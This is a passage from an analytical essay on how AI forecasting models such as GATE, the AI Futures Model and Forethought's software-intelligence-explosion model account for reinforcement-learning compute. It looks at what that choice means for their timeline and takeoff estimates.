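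The study came out before o1, so a user has good reason to try other values. Raising i to 10^7, the top of the range, adds one OOM of capability, while lowering m from 2 to 1 adds 2.5 OOMs. With GATE's numbers, RL would therefore add more capability by making each additional unit of thinking more useful than by only letting models think for longer. Other researchers have since directly estimated exchange rates between RL and inference compute.

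The main weakness here is that i is a constant. GATE has equations for how chips, software and the training run improve, but none for how i changes, so the planner cannot raise it by spending more on RL. The user must choose one value for the whole simulation, so it applies from 2025, even in years before the RL that would have produced it has taken place.

The surcharge formula also fails to describe what RL does to running costs. In GATE, more training never raises the cost of running a digital worker. The economist Ben Golub questioned this in a review that Epoch AI published, noting that the largest models tend to have the highest prices per token. He supposed the idea was that a larger model solves a problem more directly, and asked for an explicit argument. That idea is plausible for pretraining. But reasoning training works partly by teaching a model to take longer over a problem,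 so if its compute is included in C_T, the formula can lower inference costs when it should raise them.

### What a single measure leaves out

The paper acknowledges that effective compute combines two kinds of progress. Some improvements lower the cost of tasks AI can already do, as when distillation trains a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one. Others let AI do new tasks, perhaps without making the old ones much cheaper. The paper concludes that automation could arrive earlier or later than GATE implies, but it doesn't model the two kinds separately because researchers don't understand the relationship between them well enough.

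RL helped the larger chess models of Shen and colleagues mainly on their first try at a puzzle. Such a gain makes existing ability more reliable and cheaper to use. It could have great economic value without extending the range of tasks a model can do as far as a tenfold larger pretraining run would. If so, entering it in GATE as a tenfold rise in S or C_T would overstate automation, although no one has worked out by how much.

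Effective compute also ignores whether operations can run at the same time. The paper cites research finding that the time chips need to exchange data could severely limit training runs somewhere between 10^28 and 10^31 FLOP. This could affect GATE's default scenario, because even with software at its ceiling of 10^4, a run of 10^34 effective FLOP takes about 10^30 actual FLOP. RL may be more affected than pretraining, since a model has to generate a long attempt one token at a time, and adding chips can only speed this up so far.

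Like Davidson's model, GATE omits the supply of training data. The paper says this could make its timelines too optimistic, and gives as examples the exhaustion of public text and the cost of collecting data for physical tasks. The documentation does count better data as a software improvement, but this means that research spending produces better data, including good RL tasks, in the same way as it produces better algorithms.

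### Scenarios and later versions

In GATE's documentation, Epoch AI describes the results as conditional on the chosen inputs and on the assumption that only physical compute and better algorithms improve AI, and does not present them as its own forecast. It recommends the model for studying the general dynamics of automation and warns that the numbers are much less reliable.

GATE's dates are a poor guide to when anything will happen. In the model's default results, which Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux*, the planner would invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025 and world output would grow by 23% in 2027. They call that growth rate extremely unlikely. The planner knows in advance that full automation is possible and roughly what it will cost, so it starts spending on a scale that no real investor has matched. Comparing two runs that differ only in where RL enters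 would be more informative, but Epoch AI has not published such a comparison. According to the documentation, the most important inputs are T, G and the returns to hardware and software research, and a sensitivity analysis is still planned.

The spending also limits how much an RL gain can speed up later research, because the input to software research is money, not the labour of AI researchers. Potlogea and Ho note that S could rise by several OOMs in a year only if the whole economy grew by roughly 1,000%. They conclude that GATE cannot produce a software intelligence explosion in the usual sense, where AI improves its own software very quickly while the rest of the economy changes little. An RL gain counted as software therefore cannot cause a runaway takeoff in GATE, however large the gain is.

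There is no sign of a later version that treats RL separately. The June 2025 essay by Potlogea and Ho uses the original model, and the documentation had the same equations in November 2026, with a wider range for the software ceiling. In its report on 2025, Epoch AI (2026) said that further work on GATE would involve calibrating it with real-world data. For 2026, it also planned a separate interactive model that extrapolates trends in revenue and compute.

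## The AI Futures Project models: effective compute inferred from task length

Cotra, Davidson and Epoch AI all took the training requirement from comparisons with biology. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, infers it from a trend in what AI systems can already do.

The trend is the growth of METR's time horizon, the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete at a given success rate. METR measures a task's length by the time skilled people need for it. AI systems complete most tasks that take a person less than a minute and do worse as tasks get longer. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the success rates, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. The AI Futures Project mostly uses the stricter 80% horizon, which is shorter.

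A system's time horizon reflects any improvement RL makes to its ability to do long tasks, regardless of how the compute is counted. But a forecaster also has to estimate how much effective compute produced that improvement and how fast effective compute will keep growing, and both estimates depend on how RL compute is counted.

### The AI 2027 forecast

AI 2027 is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates AI research during 2027. One of its supplements forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI as productive as a company would be with 30 times as many coders, each as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast. Eli Lifland, who worked on this forecast, extended METR's trend to the time horizon he thought such an AI would need.

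In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an AXRP podcast interview published in August 2026, Lifland says he measured the trend against the logarithm of effective compute because he did not expect inputs to keep growing at a steady rate. He argues that investment and hiring cannot keep up their current pace into the 2030s, and that AI may speed up research. He put 45% on exponential growth, in which every doubling of the horizon takes the same number of orders of magnitude of effective compute. He gave another 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes fewer orders of magnitude than the last, and 10% to growth slower than exponential.

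The case for superexponential growth is that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, at which point the horizon is infinite. Lifland also thinks an AI that can do a 100-year task needs few new skills for a 500-year one, while going from one minute to five takes many. If the first doubling takes d OOMs and each later one takes q times as many as the one before, n doublings take

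d × (1 − q^n) / (1 − q)

With q at 0.9, the rough value in the 2025 forecast, infinitely many doublings take only 10d. *AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with median inputs, the old forecast put the superhuman coder in January 2027 under superexponential growth and September 2028 under exponential growth.

The forecast ignored diminishing returns, which was a serious error. It assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast from then on. Correcting this and lowering the estimates of how much AI helps along the way added about two years to the forecast. These and other changes, including slower growth in compute and staff, moved the median-input date from January 2027 to December 2031.

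In May 2025 Lifland also wrote notes on how fast software and hardware were improving. He estimated that training compute grew by a factor of 4.5 a year. Comparisons of the compute needed to reach a fixed score suggested that software improved by a factor of 2.5 to 3.5 a year on text prediction and general knowledge, and by more than 10 on mathematics and coding. Comparisons of successive Alibaba Qwen models at fixed compute suggested a factor of about 4. He chose 4 as his estimate for software, then raised it to 6.3 because some innovations help more at larger scale. Combined with the growth in training compute, this multiplies effective compute by 28 each year, or 1.45 OOMs, compared with the factor of 12 that Crox used.

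RL affects both the software and hardware estimates in these notes. A rough tally of post-training improvements between 2020 and 2024 gave a tenfold gain each year. Lifland thought the method too weak to rely on much, but wanted forecasters to allow for such gains where other estimates missed them. On the hardware side, he listed the shift of compute to RL, which is harder to scale up, as a reason to expect slower growth. He still kept growth at 4.5 times a year through 2027, then had it fall to 1.55 times a year between 2028 and 2031.

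### From task length to a training requirement

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 replaced this forecast with a single simulation of both timelines and takeoff. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading company's entire coding staff. It uses the familiar equation

E(t) = C_train(t) × S(t)

where E(t) is the training compute it would take to match the best models of time t using the present-day training process.

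Brendan Halstead, one of the model's authors, explains how time horizons enter it in the comments under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the forum version of the announcement. The procedure has four steps:

1. Simulate AI research as if researchers had no help from AI. This gives a value of effective compute for each date.
2. Replace the dates in METR's trend with these values, so that the trend relates time horizon to effective compute.
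3. Extend the trend to the horizon that an Automated Coder needs, and read off the effective compute.
4. Draw an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute. It has to reach 100% at the value from step 3 and match current estimates of how much AI speeds up coding.

If the 80% horizon is half an hour and an Automated Coder needs a horizon of three working years of 2,000 hours each, as Kokotajlo required in December, the horizon has to double about 13.6 times. Lifland's median estimate of the present doubling time was 5.5 months. If effective compute grows by 1.45 OOMs a year, each doubling takes 0.66 OOMs, and the Automated Coder is about 9 OOMs of effective compute away.

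The authors disagree widely about the required horizon. Lifland's figure was around 125 years, which Kokotajlo called overkill. Going from 3 years to 125 takes 5.4 doublings. With exponential growth, at 5.5 months per doubling, that is about two and a half years. With q at 0.9 and effective compute growing steadily, the same increase takes less than six months. Lifland now puts 90% probability on superexponential growth, with a wide range for q, so the disagreement affects his forecast less than it seems.

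After step 4, time horizons have no further role. Progress comes from a research equation:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R

R is research effort, which combines coding labour, compute for experiments, and "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Each OOM of S requires β OOMs of accumulated research effort, so a high β means that ideas quickly get harder to find. As AI takes over coding and then research taste, R rises and S grows faster. The higher effective compute then makes the next AI better at research.

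For takeoff, the AI Futures Project compares β with m, which measures how much research taste improves with effective compute. If m is larger than β, better taste alone can make software progress accelerate, even with no additional chips. The median values in December were 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m. At those values, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, however, successive doublings get faster.

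### Where RL compute goes

According to a summary in the same forum discussion, the model divides the leading company's compute in fixed percentages among training, experiments and running AI coders. It does not divide the training share, C_train, any further, so C_train includes both the pretraining and the RL that go into a production model. Trials of new RL methods presumably count as experiments.

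Halstead acknowledges that fixed percentages are a simplification. He suggests one could calculate the training budget from the size of a company's main training system and the fraction of the year it spends training production models. That budget would also include RL without separating it from other training. The hardware estimates that accompanied AI 2027 don't separate RL either. AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast* measures supply by counting chips above a performance threshold just below Nvidia's A100.

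C_train is therefore one pool, as in GATE, and any gain from RL that growth in the pool does not explain must come from S.

Halstead reasons similarly about actual progress, arguing in other forum comments that AI progress has probably sped up in the past couple of years while growth in training compute has not, so software progress must have sped up. He points out that RL on checkable tasks accelerated post-training in 2024, and that the usual estimate of threefold software progress a year leaves this out. His median estimate since the start of 2023 is tenfold a year.

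His preferred evidence is a regression on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. He predicts a model's score from its training compute and release date, then calculates how much less compute a model needs each year to reach the same score. He estimates about 8 to 30 times less, depending on which models he includes. This method again attributes to software any improvement that the amount of training compute doesn't explain, so if a FLOP of RL raises scores more than a FLOP of pretraining, the excess counts as software progress.

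The split between C_train and S does not affect effective compute up to today, or m, which relates research taste to effective compute as a whole. But it does affect β, which the AI Futures Project estimates from the history of software progress and research effort. If gains from scaling up RL are credited to research, β will be too low and takeoff too fast, which is also the problem with refitting Davidson's r to recent years. For example, if the past growth of S, in OOMs, has been overstated by a tenth, the true median of β is about 0.35, and each doubling of AI's effect on research speed takes about 32% longer than the last instead of 20%.

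Halstead's rough calculation for OpenAI is more sensitive to how RL is counted. He estimates that since January 2023 the company's staff has grown 2.3 times a year and its compute for experiments 3.7 times, while software has improved tenfold a year. Software efficiency has therefore doubled 1.8 times for each doubling of experiment compute and 2.8 times for each doubling of staff. In simple models, software progress can accelerate without more chips if this ratio is above 1. If scaling up RL accounted for a factor of three in the tenfold improvement, which is plausible, the two ratios would fall to 0.9 and 1.4, and the first would no longer meet that condition. Halstead does not rely on the calculation, mainly because a shortage of experiment compute could hold back even unlimited coding labour.

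### Kokotajlo's explanation of the faster trend

The AI Futures Model has no separate variable for RL, but RL affects how Kokotajlo chooses his inputs. METR suspected in its original report that the seven-month doubling time had shortened in 2024, but it had only six data points, according to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*. METR confirmed the faster trend in early 2026 with a revised benchmark that added longer tasks and dropped some flawed ones.

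In the December announcement, Kokotajlo considers whether this could be the start of superexponential growth. In theory, growth should pick up a year or two before horizons shoot to infinity. He thinks this is possible but unlikely, since other benchmarks sped up too and there is no similar reason to expect superexponential growth on those. (Epoch AI's one measure without an acceleration was a test that RL training had not focused on.)

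He finds it very plausible that the cause is instead the rapid scale-up of RL since 2024, and that companies will "run into headwinds as RL becomes the majority of training compute". Growth in time horizons should then slow to around its long-run average. He expected this to begin around the end of 2025, or whenever RL reached that share.

He tested how much the shape of the trend matters by varying it while keeping his other inputs fixed. His preferred superexponential trend put the Automated Coder in 2029, while a pure exponential put it in 2034. An exponential with a doubling time of about four months, which he associates with the RL era, put it in 2030. He was not sure that the other inputs should stay fixed, because the time horizon required for an Automated Coder depends on which curve one assumes.

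If Kokotajlo is right about RL, the 2030 date is hard to defend as an exponential forecast, because it depends on a four-month doubling time continuing well past when he expects it to end. His explanation supports a date closer to 2034, but somewhat before it because part of the fast period still lay ahead. His own forecast was earlier than both dates, mainly because he prefers superexponential growth on theoretical grounds.

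His case for short timelines also relies on RL. He thinks that scaled-up versions of current systems could automate nearly all AI research if companies trained them in RL environments that were orders of magnitude more diverse and often had much longer tasks. Under Cotra's formula, longer tasks with late feedback require more compute per sample, so this plan would need much more RL compute just when he expects growth in RL compute to slow. The two views are compatible if the variety of environments matters more than the quantity of compute, or if total budgets keep growing quickly.

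The model has no input for the supply of environments either. Lifland says the model implicitly assumes that data improve in proportion to algorithms, and he makes his own forecast somewhat later because data could be a bottleneck.

### Can one doubling time represent a temporary acceleration?

A commenter on the forum version of the announcement objected that it did not address whether the acceleration might be temporary. The commenter argued that companies are scaling up methods that are much more expensive to scale than pretraining, and that progress looks fast because these methods started from very low baselines. ECI scores started rising faster at least 18 months before AI coding tools could have helped researchers much, so the commenter concluded that AI assistance cannot explain the change. Progress could also have come from a one-off improvement in data from paying experts and from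 longer thinking at inference, which users pay for each time. The commenter also cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that scaling RL up another million-fold is unaffordable.

Lifland replied that his uncertainty about the present doubling time basically covered this. His median of 5.5 months was already longer than the recent trend might suggest. He agreed that AI had hardly sped up research yet, and his median inputs gave a speedup of 1.1 times. He also thought that inference accounted for only a small part of the relevant gains, so he saw no reason to slow the trend further because of it.

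Another participant disputed the claim that pretraining had stalled. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's disappointing model of early 2025, used ten times the compute of its predecessor, not a hundred times, and people compared it with o3, which benefited from RL. The participant expected pretraining to become more important again because much larger data centres were under construction. If that happens while RL growth slows, overall progress may slow less than Kokotajlo expects.

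Whether Lifland's answer works depends on what the forecast is for. In the earlier example, the horizon has to double 13.6 times. Ignoring superexponential growth and changes in the growth of inputs, this takes 95 months at seven months per doubling, 75 at 5.5 months and 54 at four months. If the horizon instead doubles every four months until RL reaches its limit and every seven months afterwards, the total depends on how long the fast period lasts. If it lasts another 27 months, the total is again 75 months, so a single doubling time of 5.5 months gives the right date. If it lasts only one more year, the total is 86 months, which corresponds to a single doubling time of 6.3 months.

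A range of doubling times can therefore represent uncertainty about when the fast period will end if one wants only the date of a single milestone, but it gives the wrong path to that date. After 27 months, the horizon would be about 54 hours in the two-speed case and 15 hours with a steady doubling time of 5.5 months, although both reach a three-year horizon at the same time. A forecaster who assumed the steady rate would see AI far ahead of the forecast and would probably shorten the doubling time just before progress slowed.

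New data also change the forecast by different amounts in the two cases. If the two-speed account is right, each further month of fast growth brings the milestone forward by only three quarters of a month. If there is a single doubling time, shortening it from 5.5 months to 4 brings the milestone forward by 20 months.

The model relates task length to effective compute, so an error in the estimated growth rate of effective compute also leads to an error in the training requirement. Suppose effective compute normally grows by 1.45 OOMs a year, so that a seven-month doubling of task length takes 0.85 OOMs. If RL has temporarily shortened the doubling time to four months, effective compute must be growing by about 2.5 OOMs a year. A forecaster who still assumes 1.45 will conclude that a doubling takes only 0.48 OOMs and that the Automated Coder is 6.5 OOMs away rather than 11.5.

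RL could distort the superexponential assumption in a similar way. In the interview with AXRP, Lifland says he sets q mainly by judging how much harder some increases in task length are than others, but also gives a little weight to fitting past data. This makes him uneasy because his reasons for expecting superexponential growth have little to do with the recent trend. If RL caused the recent acceleration, fitting q to it would make the model project a temporary boost as growth that keeps speeding up.

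Forecasters could instead extrapolate against calendar time without accounting for inputs. Another commenter under the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* post argued that this would work better until shortly before AI automates coding. The commenter thought that someone in 1990 who tried to adjust Moore's law for investment in semiconductors would have made worse predictions than someone who simply extended the line. In reply, a participant cited a 2013 study by Nagy and colleagues of 62 technologies, in which predictions from cumulative production did slightly better than predictions from time. For RL, the calendar approach in effect assumes that companies find a new source of progress whenever an old one weakens. That may be true over decades, but it doesn't help a forecaster choose between extending the seven-month trend and the four-month one.

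Kokotajlo himself suggests a better option, which is to include some chance each year that a new paradigm changes the slope. RL would then be one such change, with a start and an end, and a later discovery could bring another. The authors have not built this into the model. They could also treat RL as a temporary boost to effective compute growth, since the model already lets other inputs slow over time, but they would need to estimate how much of the recent growth came from scaling up RL.

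### What changed in 2026

In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimates of the present doubling time in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo lowered his from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5. They did so after switching to METR's revised benchmark and re-examining its data, and after new models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo also lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

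The slowdown that Kokotajlo had expected around the end of 2025 had evidently not arrived. That counts against his timing but not necessarily against his explanation, since he had allowed for a later date if RL took longer to become the majority of training compute. If RL was still driving the trend, a few more months of fast growth were a reason to move the forecast by a few months. The authors instead shortened the doubling time, which extended the faster pace into the years after RL's expected slowdown.

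Lifland's AXRP interview came out in August, but the medians he gives in it, 2029 for Kokotajlo and 2032 for himself, predate the April update. He put about a 25% chance on the Automated Coder arriving in the late 2030s or later. He explains this long tail by saying that if AI has not automated research by the 2030s, growth in compute and research staff will slow a great deal, and each further doubling of the time horizon will take longer. The model represents this slowdown, because it affects C_train and research effort as a whole.

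Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, report that their timelines had shortened slightly by August. They also added two ways of setting the training requirement for an Automated Coder, because they were dissatisfied with time horizons. It is unclear which horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon is enough, and people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend is.

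Their favourite new method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They extrapolate uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds. In a simplified version of the method, Kokotajlo's medians are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder at about May 2028. The other new method relates the leading AI developer's revenue to its models' ECI scores and extrapolates until revenue reaches the level they associate with an Automated Coder.

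Kokotajlo was struck that his guesses for uplift, revenue and time horizon all gave nearly the same date, and became somewhat more confident. The agreement is some protection against a bad guess about any one measure. It is less informative about RL, because all three methods start from growth rates of the past year or two, when companies were scaling up RL. The evidence for uplift covers an especially short period. Surveys of Anthropic's employees showed it rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies that the part of uplift above 1 doubled about every two months. The authors lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because Anthropic's Mythos model was above the long-term trend, and Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to colleagues. If the doubling time were eight months, the simplified calculation would give June 2029.

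The August version also corrected an error that resembles the problem with RL. The earlier model assumed that present progress was about what researchers would achieve without AI. As AI began to help noticeably, this assumption led to an underestimate of the growth in effective compute behind the observed trend in time horizons. The model therefore set the effective compute required for an Automated Coder too low and predicted its arrival too early. The calibration now accounts for AI's help. A temporary boost from RL would cause the same error if the inputs for C_train and S leave it out, but the August update describes no similar correction.

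The model now also simulates the leading company's training run explicitly, because a company has to train a new AI model before it can benefit from better algorithms. This makes takeoff somewhat slower and makes it possible to study policies that limit compute. The website now shows ECI by default instead of effective compute. Lifland and colleagues explain that software efficiency is only meaningful relative to some measure of ability, and that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

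The calculations, though, still use a single number for training compute. Each tenfold increase in it adds a fixed number of ECI points, and software research adds more over time. The model equates the current growth of effective compute with an ECI growth rate of 15 points a year, about twice the rate before 2024. If RL caused the speedup and then levels off, ECI growth could fall back towards its old rate even while total compute and research effort grow as projected.

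There may also be an effect in the other direction. Halstead writes that the input series are rough, that nobody had updated them since December, and that he now expects more investment in AI hardware than he did then. The series also barely account for a rumoured "pretraining overhang", presumably room for larger pretraining runs that companies have not yet used, which could push progress above trend in 2026. For these and other reasons, he reduced the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. A late return to pretraining could hide a slowdown in RL for a year or more, and the time horizons and ECI scores that the authors use would not show whether progress came from pretraining or RL.

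## Two models driven by research effort: a compute slowdown and a software-only takeoff

Research effort in the AI Futures Model combines labour with compute for experiments. Two other models use nearly the same equation but let only one of these inputs grow. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, treat experiment compute as the only input and ask what happens to METR's time horizons if companies expand their compute more slowly. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden instead hold compute fixed and ask how far AI could improve its own software.

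The first model counts RL compute as hardware, within a total that includes all compute for research and training. The second counts the gains from RL as software.

### Tying both drivers of progress to compute

Whitfill and colleagues write the time horizon as a function of A × C, where C is training compute and A is software efficiency (S in the earlier formulas). Algorithms improve according to

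dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here, E means compute for experiments, not effective compute. λ measures how much running more experiments helps, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β, so more experiments raise it and past progress lowers it. If E grows steadily, the two effects come into balance, and A grows λ/β times as fast as E in OOMs per year. Compute therefore drives progress both directly, through larger training runs, and indirectly, through the experiments that improve algorithms. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of a company's research compute, growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in total research compute.

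If both kinds of compute grow fourfold a year, each grows by 0.60 OOMs a year. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, so algorithmic progress adds 0.57 OOMs a year and effective compute grows by 1.17 OOMs a year. They estimate that each OOM of effective compute lengthens the horizon by 0.454 OOMs. The horizon then grows by 0.53 OOMs a year and doubles every 6.8 months, close to METR's original figure of seven months. If compute grows only twofold a year, these growth rates halve and the horizon doubles every 13.6 months.

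The 0.454 figure comes from two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share their algorithms and differ mainly in size and compute, which isolates the effect of compute. Once the results are adjusted for how well each model's size suited its training data, a single slope fits both families' results well over about four orders of magnitude, with some flattening at the top.

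Leaving labour out is a strong assumption, and the authors acknowledge that it rules out a takeoff driven by software alone. But it has little effect on a forecast about slower compute growth. When they add human researchers to the equation, halving compute growth lowers horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

### The forecast delays

To estimate past growth, Whitfill and colleagues compiled OpenAI's spending on research compute from 2018 to 2025, using tax filings and Epoch AI's data, and converted the dollars into FLOP. For the years through 2030, they used OpenAI's spending projections, as reported by The Information, and assumed that growth continues at the 2029–2030 rate after that. In this projection, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows.

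A one-month horizon at 50% success then arrives in 2033, instead of the 2029 given by simply extending the trend. At 80% success, the delay grows from four years to seven, because the 80% horizon is shorter at any given date and more of its growth has to happen after 2028. Delays lengthen further if returns to compute also diminish, as the flattening in the two model families might indicate. A one-week horizon at 50% success would then come seven years late instead of two.

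The compute series covers training and experiments and excludes the compute that serves customers. It should therefore include RL runs and the compute used to generate attempts during them, but it doesn't separate these from pretraining. The conversion from dollars may be inaccurate for recent years. It requires a guess about what fraction of its chips' peak speed OpenAI achieves, and that fraction is lower for RL than for pretraining. A rate suited to pretraining would overstate how many operations OpenAI has been buying since RL became a large expense.

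### A fit that spans the start of reasoning training

The derivation requires both compute and time horizons to have grown at constant rates through 2025, which no longer looks true of time horizons. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that on METR's revised benchmark, the time-horizon doubling time was 196 days for 2019–2025 as a whole but 131 days since 2023. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts it at 89 days since 2024. The forum post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* found that two joined lines fit better than a single straight line, even with a penalty for the extra parameters.

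The problem is clear when Whitfill and colleagues use their model to estimate algorithmic progress. They divide the growth rate of the horizon by 0.454 to get the growth rate of effective compute, then subtract the growth rate of training compute. They estimate progress of about 3.5 times a year, with a confidence interval from 2 to 37, and consider it an advantage that this figure includes post-training. But if training compute grows fourfold a year, the same calculation gives 18 times a year when the horizon doubles every 131 days, and about 130 times when it doubles every 89 days.

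A 130-fold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency is implausible, so 0.454 is probably the wrong slope for this period. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 had no reasoning training, so the slope describes gains from more pretraining and may not apply to RL compute or to models that generate longer reasoning before they answer. The recent trend may also overstate progress outside programming and mathematics. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration it found is concentrated in those two areas, where programs can check answers and RL works best, and METR's tasks are mostly software tasks.

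If the boost from RL is temporary, as Kokotajlo expects, its effect on the forecast depends on its size. A commenter under *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argued that the boost would bring the long-term trend forward by less than a year if it ended soon. The later post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* considers two years of fast growth, which would make horizons about ten times as long as under the old trend, or put them two years ahead of it. The two-year estimate now seems closer to correct, because fast growth continued into 2026.

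A one-time gain of this kind would shorten the delays that Whitfill and colleagues forecast, because AI would reach more of the milestones before compute growth slows in 2028, just as it reaches the 50% milestones earlier than the 80% ones. Their broader point, that slower compute growth means slower progress, could still hold both before and after the gain.

Whitfill and colleagues' formula uses only total compute, however, so it would not capture a slowdown in RL alone. If RL compute stops growing faster than the rest of the budget in 2027, time horizons could return to doubling every seven months while total compute stays on trend. The formula would show no slowdown until 2028. A forecaster who adjusted the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth using only data since 2024 would make this error worse.

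### A takeoff with fixed hardware

If experiment compute stops growing altogether, progress in Whitfill and colleagues' equation fades, because nothing offsets the increasing difficulty of finding improvements. Davidson and Houlden add something that can offset it. Their simulation starts when AI can replace every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. From then on, better software means more research labour:

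dS/dt ∝ R^λ × S^(1−β), with R = L^α × C^(1−α) and L ∝ S

L is the labour of AI researchers and C is compute for experiments, which stays constant. S covers everything except additional compute, including algorithms, data, fine-tuning, scaffolding (the programs that developers build around a model) and "inference-time techniques like o1".

S is also measured in an unusual way here. It doubles when an improvement helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. Better training can therefore count as more than one doubling if it makes each copy smarter.

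The returns to software research, r, are the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. In these symbols, r = αλ/β. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses an example to show why progress speeds up only if r is above 1. One AI researcher writes a paper a month and doubles its software after two papers, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. The doubling after that takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in 4.5 months. Progress slows, and r is about 0.63. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, the two researchers need 1.5 months, the next doubling is even faster, and r is about 1.7. In theory, the doubling times then shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into eight months.

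At r = 1, each doubling of software takes twice as much research as the one before, and there are twice as many researchers to do it, so the pace stays constant. Improvements get harder to find in all three cases, but progress speeds up only if the difficulty grows more slowly than the workforce.

In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, each doubling takes

2^(αλ × (1/r − 1))

times as long as the previous one. They use a log-uniform distribution for r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, which gives about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first. With their median of 0.3 for αλ, each doubling initially takes 37% longer than the last at r = 0.4, 3% less at r = 1.2 and 14% less at r = 3.6. At the median, then, acceleration is slight.

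The takeoff also ends, because they assume that r falls by a fixed amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit of what software can do, 6 to 16 OOMs away. They suppose that the first fully automated researcher will take 10^28 FLOP to train, four OOMs more than a person uses in their first 30 years of learning. Allowing for error, that leaves 2 to 6 OOMs before AI learns as efficiently as people. They add 4 to 10 more because human learning is far from optimal. People learn from relatively little data, much of it irrelevant to their work, and the brain has physical constraints that computers don't. They call this a massive uncertainty. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after a sixth of the distance to the limit, or about two OOMs in the median case.

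Full automation also brings an immediate speedup of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. Davidson and Houlden estimate a roughly 60% chance that software alone would compress at least three years of AI progress into one, and a 20% chance that it would compress ten. A year of progress means a year at the recent pace from hardware and software combined. They attribute half of that pace to hardware and half to software, so three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvement.

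### How the estimate of r was built

Nobody has measured r for an AI company that has automated its research. Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers, and adjust it five times:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
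| Better training makes AI smarter as well as cheaper (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Post-training improvements (× 1.45) | 4 |
| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| No new hardware scales at which to find easy improvements (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before AI automates research | 1.2 |

The size of the post-training adjustment is judged rather than measured. The authors mention fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting, and add that OpenAI developed o1 with such techniques. They chose a modest multiplier because improvements to a single pretrained model might soon run out. Eth and Davidson had allowed for a factor of up to two. This was partly because Anthropic had informally estimated that post-training was worth a threefold increase in compute each year, about as much as better pretraining algorithms. The adjustment matters because the median is so close to the threshold. Without it, the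 other adjustments would put the median at about 0.8.

Post-training also affects the starting speed. Davidson and Houlden take Epoch AI's doubling time of eight or nine months for training efficiency, shorten it to six months to allow for post-training, and then halve it because smarter AI is worth more than additional copies. They apply the eightfold speedup to the resulting three-month doubling time.

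Other estimates of r are similar, but they also depend on what counts as input. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill estimate r from the growth of staff, compute and software at an AI company. Allowing for compute bottlenecks cuts r about threefold, to below 1. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9, which don't allow for those bottlenecks. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in this range and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

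Much therefore depends on whether labour can replace compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Wu, expresses this as the elasticity of substitution between the two. If the elasticity is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits research however many AI researchers there are, and a software-only explosion is possible only if progress would also explode with a constant human workforce. Davidson and Houlden set the elasticity at exactly 1. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson argues that there is a good chance compute won't be a serious constraint until the late stages of the explosion.

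### Gains that would not recur

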